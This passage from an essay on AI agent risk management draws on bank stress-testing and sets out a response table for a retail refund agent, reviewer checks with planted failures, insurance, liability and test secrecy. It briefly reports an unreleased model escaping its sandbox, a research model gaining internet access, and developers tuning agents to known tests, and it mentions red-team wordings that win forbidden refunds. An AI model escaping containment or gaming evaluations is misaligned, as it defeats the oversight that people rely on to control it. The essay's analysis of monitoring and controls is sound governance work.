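The argument is convincing for leaked addresses but too strong for refunds. Forbidden refunds lose only money, which the retailer can replace, and an $80,000 reserve would cover the most the agent could lose between reviews. Courts also regularly put a price on injuries and lost privacy. Nagaraj and Lee are right that such prices involve value judgements, but even without a price, someone has to decide how much to spend on preventing each harm.

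### The theorem on irreversible harm

Nagaraj and Lee turn the last of these reasons into a theorem. They prove that no amount of spending on detection and rollback can satisfy a limit on the worst cases of irreversible harm if review cannot intercept the irreversible action, a condition their result on monitoring shares. An evaluator can establish this before running any simulation.

As a simplified example, suppose the agent reveals one customer's address to the wrong person in 0.5% of weeks, and the retailer's limit is an average of 0.1 leaks in the worst 1% of weeks. Half of those worst weeks contain a leak, so the average is 0.5, five times the limit. With better detection the retailer learns about a leak sooner, and rollback restores the database, but neither changes the average. To meet the limit, the retailer has to reduce leaks to at most 0.1% of weeks.

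These results depend on the assumption about review, which is false for some systems. Suppose an employee reads every message that contains an address before the agent sends it, and stops 90% of the wrong ones. Leaks then happen in 0.05% of weeks, and the retailer meets its limit through review alone. If the reviewer is tired and stops only 70%, leaks happen in 0.15% of weeks and the retailer exceeds its limit again. The retailer should therefore mix planted leaks into the reviewer's queue and measure what share the reviewer catches.

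If review before the action counts as prevention, the theorem that controls acting after an irreversible harm can't stop it is close to true by definition. Sorting controls by whether they act before or after the harm would still be useful, because monitoring dashboards and rollback plans are easy to mistake for protection against leaks.

The assumption also fits a single disaster better than a series of smaller ones. If a fault would leak 100 addresses evenly over a day, an alarm that stops the agent after an hour keeps about 96 of them from leaking, though it can't undo the first four leaks.

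### What insurance and liability can cover

Insurance can replace some of the missing capital, since it pays for losses that a retailer couldn't bear alone. An insurer can also demand spending caps and charge more after a failed test, much as the Basel multiplier raises a bank's capital requirement. But insurance pays only money, which compensates the person whose address leaked without protecting them.

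Shared models make such insurance harder to provide. In the earlier example, 100 shops each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in any week. If each failure costs $100,000, the insurer expects 52 claims a year and has to collect $5.2 million in premiums to break even. If the shops fail independently, claims will rarely exceed $7 million a year. If they all fail together because they rent the same model, the insurer pays nothing in most years but owes $10 million after a single bad week, and about one year in ten has at least two such weeks. The capital problem has then moved to the insurer, which needs a large reserve of its own.

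Liability, the duty to pay for harm one has caused, gives companies a reason to prevent harm, but only up to the amount they can pay. Suppose a company worth $5 million has a 1% chance of causing $50 million of harm. The expected harm is $500,000, but the owners expect to lose only $50,000. They would turn down a $200,000 repair that removed the risk, even though the repair would be well worth the money to everyone else.

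Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants liability alongside regulation. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that AI companies should pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, in proportion to their fault, and that obeying an AI law should not shield them. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital and that it is not enough on its own.

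### A response table for the refund agent

The retailer can write down its responses when it writes down its forecast:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| 0–27 failures in 200,000 conversations | Carry on |
| 28–38 failures | Investigate within a week and raise no limits in the meantime |
| 39 or more failures | Cut the refund cap from $200 to $50 |
| The grader catches fewer than 80% of planted failures | Discard the result, keep the existing limits and test again |
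| A red team finds a wording that wins forbidden refunds | Search past conversations for it, and cut the cap if nobody can block it within a day |
| A scenario test breaks a limit | Give that situation to staff until the agent passes a retest |
| A new model fails clearly more often than the old one on the same messages | Roll back to the old model |
| The payment system accepts a $201 refund, or a reverse stress test finds a route to a $100,000 loss | Turn off the refund tool until an engineer closes the gap |
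| The agent gives one customer's address to someone else | Withdraw the agent at once, and bring it back only without access to addresses |

A single leaked address leads to withdrawal, while 30 forbidden refunds lead only to an investigation. The 30 refunds cost about $2,400 and are weak evidence that anything has changed, because that count is only about twice as likely if the failure rate has doubled as it is if the forecast is right. If the retailer initially saw a 10% chance that the rate had doubled, it should now see a chance of about 20%. A count of 39 is over 1,000 times as likely if the rate has doubled, and would raise the same 10% to about 99%.

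The lower cap also works as a penalty, whereas a Basel-style financial reserve would hardly matter to the team that runs the agent. The forecast of 20 wrong refunds at $80 each comes to $1,600 a month, so raising the multiplier from 1.5 to 2 would cost the team $800. If the $50 cap sends another 3,000 requests a month to staff at $4 each, it costs $12,000. A penalty that large gives the team a reason to dispute what counts as a failure, so someone else should run the grader.

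Rollback helps only if the model caused the problem. If the nightly test conversations get the same replies as before, the customers have probably changed, and the old model may do just as badly. Rollback also requires the developer to keep the old model available, so the retailer should make this a term of its contract.

The retailer also needs a rule for lifting the restrictions. It could restore the $200 cap after another 200,000 conversations with a green result. But the lower cap makes a green result easier to get, because staff now handle many of the requests that used to go wrong. It would be fairer to compare failures per refund request that the agent handles.

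### Who chooses the test, and who sees it first

A team that will be punished for failing a test shouldn't choose its own scenarios. US banks don't choose theirs, but AI developers mostly design their own tests and decide what to publish. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei admitting that, in Anthropic's long risk reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". He gave this as a reason to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

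US banking is still debating whether firms should see the test beforehand. Bank trade groups sued the Federal Reserve in December 2024, arguing that it set capital requirements with models and scenarios that the public had no chance to comment on. In October 2025 the Fed proposed publishing both for comment. In February 2026 it left banks' stress-test capital requirements unchanged until it could consider the responses.

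The banks have a reasonable case. A hidden model may contain errors that outsiders would spot, and a bank can't plan its dividends around a number it can't predict. Barr opposed the change because banks could shape their portfolios to suit a published model, and because a model that needs public comment is slower to update. The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had to publish its whole model and never updated it, which supports the second worry.

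The case for keeping tests secret is stronger for AI than for banks. A bank has to buy or sell something to do better on a known test, but a developer can train a model on the questions.

The retailer can publish the test's rules without revealing its questions. For example, it could tell the developer that the test involves a product recall and a failing policy search, and that the agent may wrongly refuse at most 2% of customers, without naming the product or showing the messages. It can then compare the agent's results on an old, published version of the test with its results on a new one of similar difficulty. If the agent wrongly refuses 2% of customers in the old version and 10% in the new one, with 200 conversations in each, the developer has probably tuned the agent to the old version.

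### Who requires any of this

US bank regulators don't require these tests for AI agents, even at banks, and their April 2026 guidance doesn't cover such systems. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, one of the three regulators, states that failing to follow the guidance will not lead to supervisory criticism, even for the models it does cover. The regulators also promised a request for information on AI "in the near future", which would gather views without creating a rule.

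Banks must still manage their AI agents under their general risk controls, and regulators can act against unsafe practices, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The law firm also notes that the 2011 guidance called for a review of each model at least once a year, while the revised guidance sets no schedule.

Developers of the most capable models face some legal duties, but much of what happens after a bad result still depends on the companies' own rules. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

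OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* comes closest to a response table. If a model reaches a "High" capability threshold, OpenAI does not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risks. At "Critical", the safeguards must also be in place during development. An internal safety group recommends what to do. The company's leaders can reject its advice, subject to oversight by a board committee, whereas a bank's managers cannot reject the Basel multiplier applied to their bank.

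OpenAI has applied the top threshold once, to Astra's cybersecurity abilities. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company first warned that the model might reach this level, then ran more tests and concluded that it had. In response, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards but did not withdraw the model.

Containment failures have led to pauses. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to hold it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. It can also stop a job's model output within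 35 seconds of an order to halt.

OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, because new abilities make them hard to write as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power.

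Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law that would include outside testing and a waiting period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the abilities of future ones, and a government agency could extend the wait. Amodei opposes a general pause, but the government could block a release or training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports that power. He expects disputed judgement calls, however, because the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle them, whereas a count of VaR exceptions leaves much less room for dispute.

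Unlike the other rules, the waiting period applies even if the model passes every test, so it gives some protection against failures that the tests missed. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026), the company also delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety.

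Critics think 14 days is far too short. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are modest because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker.
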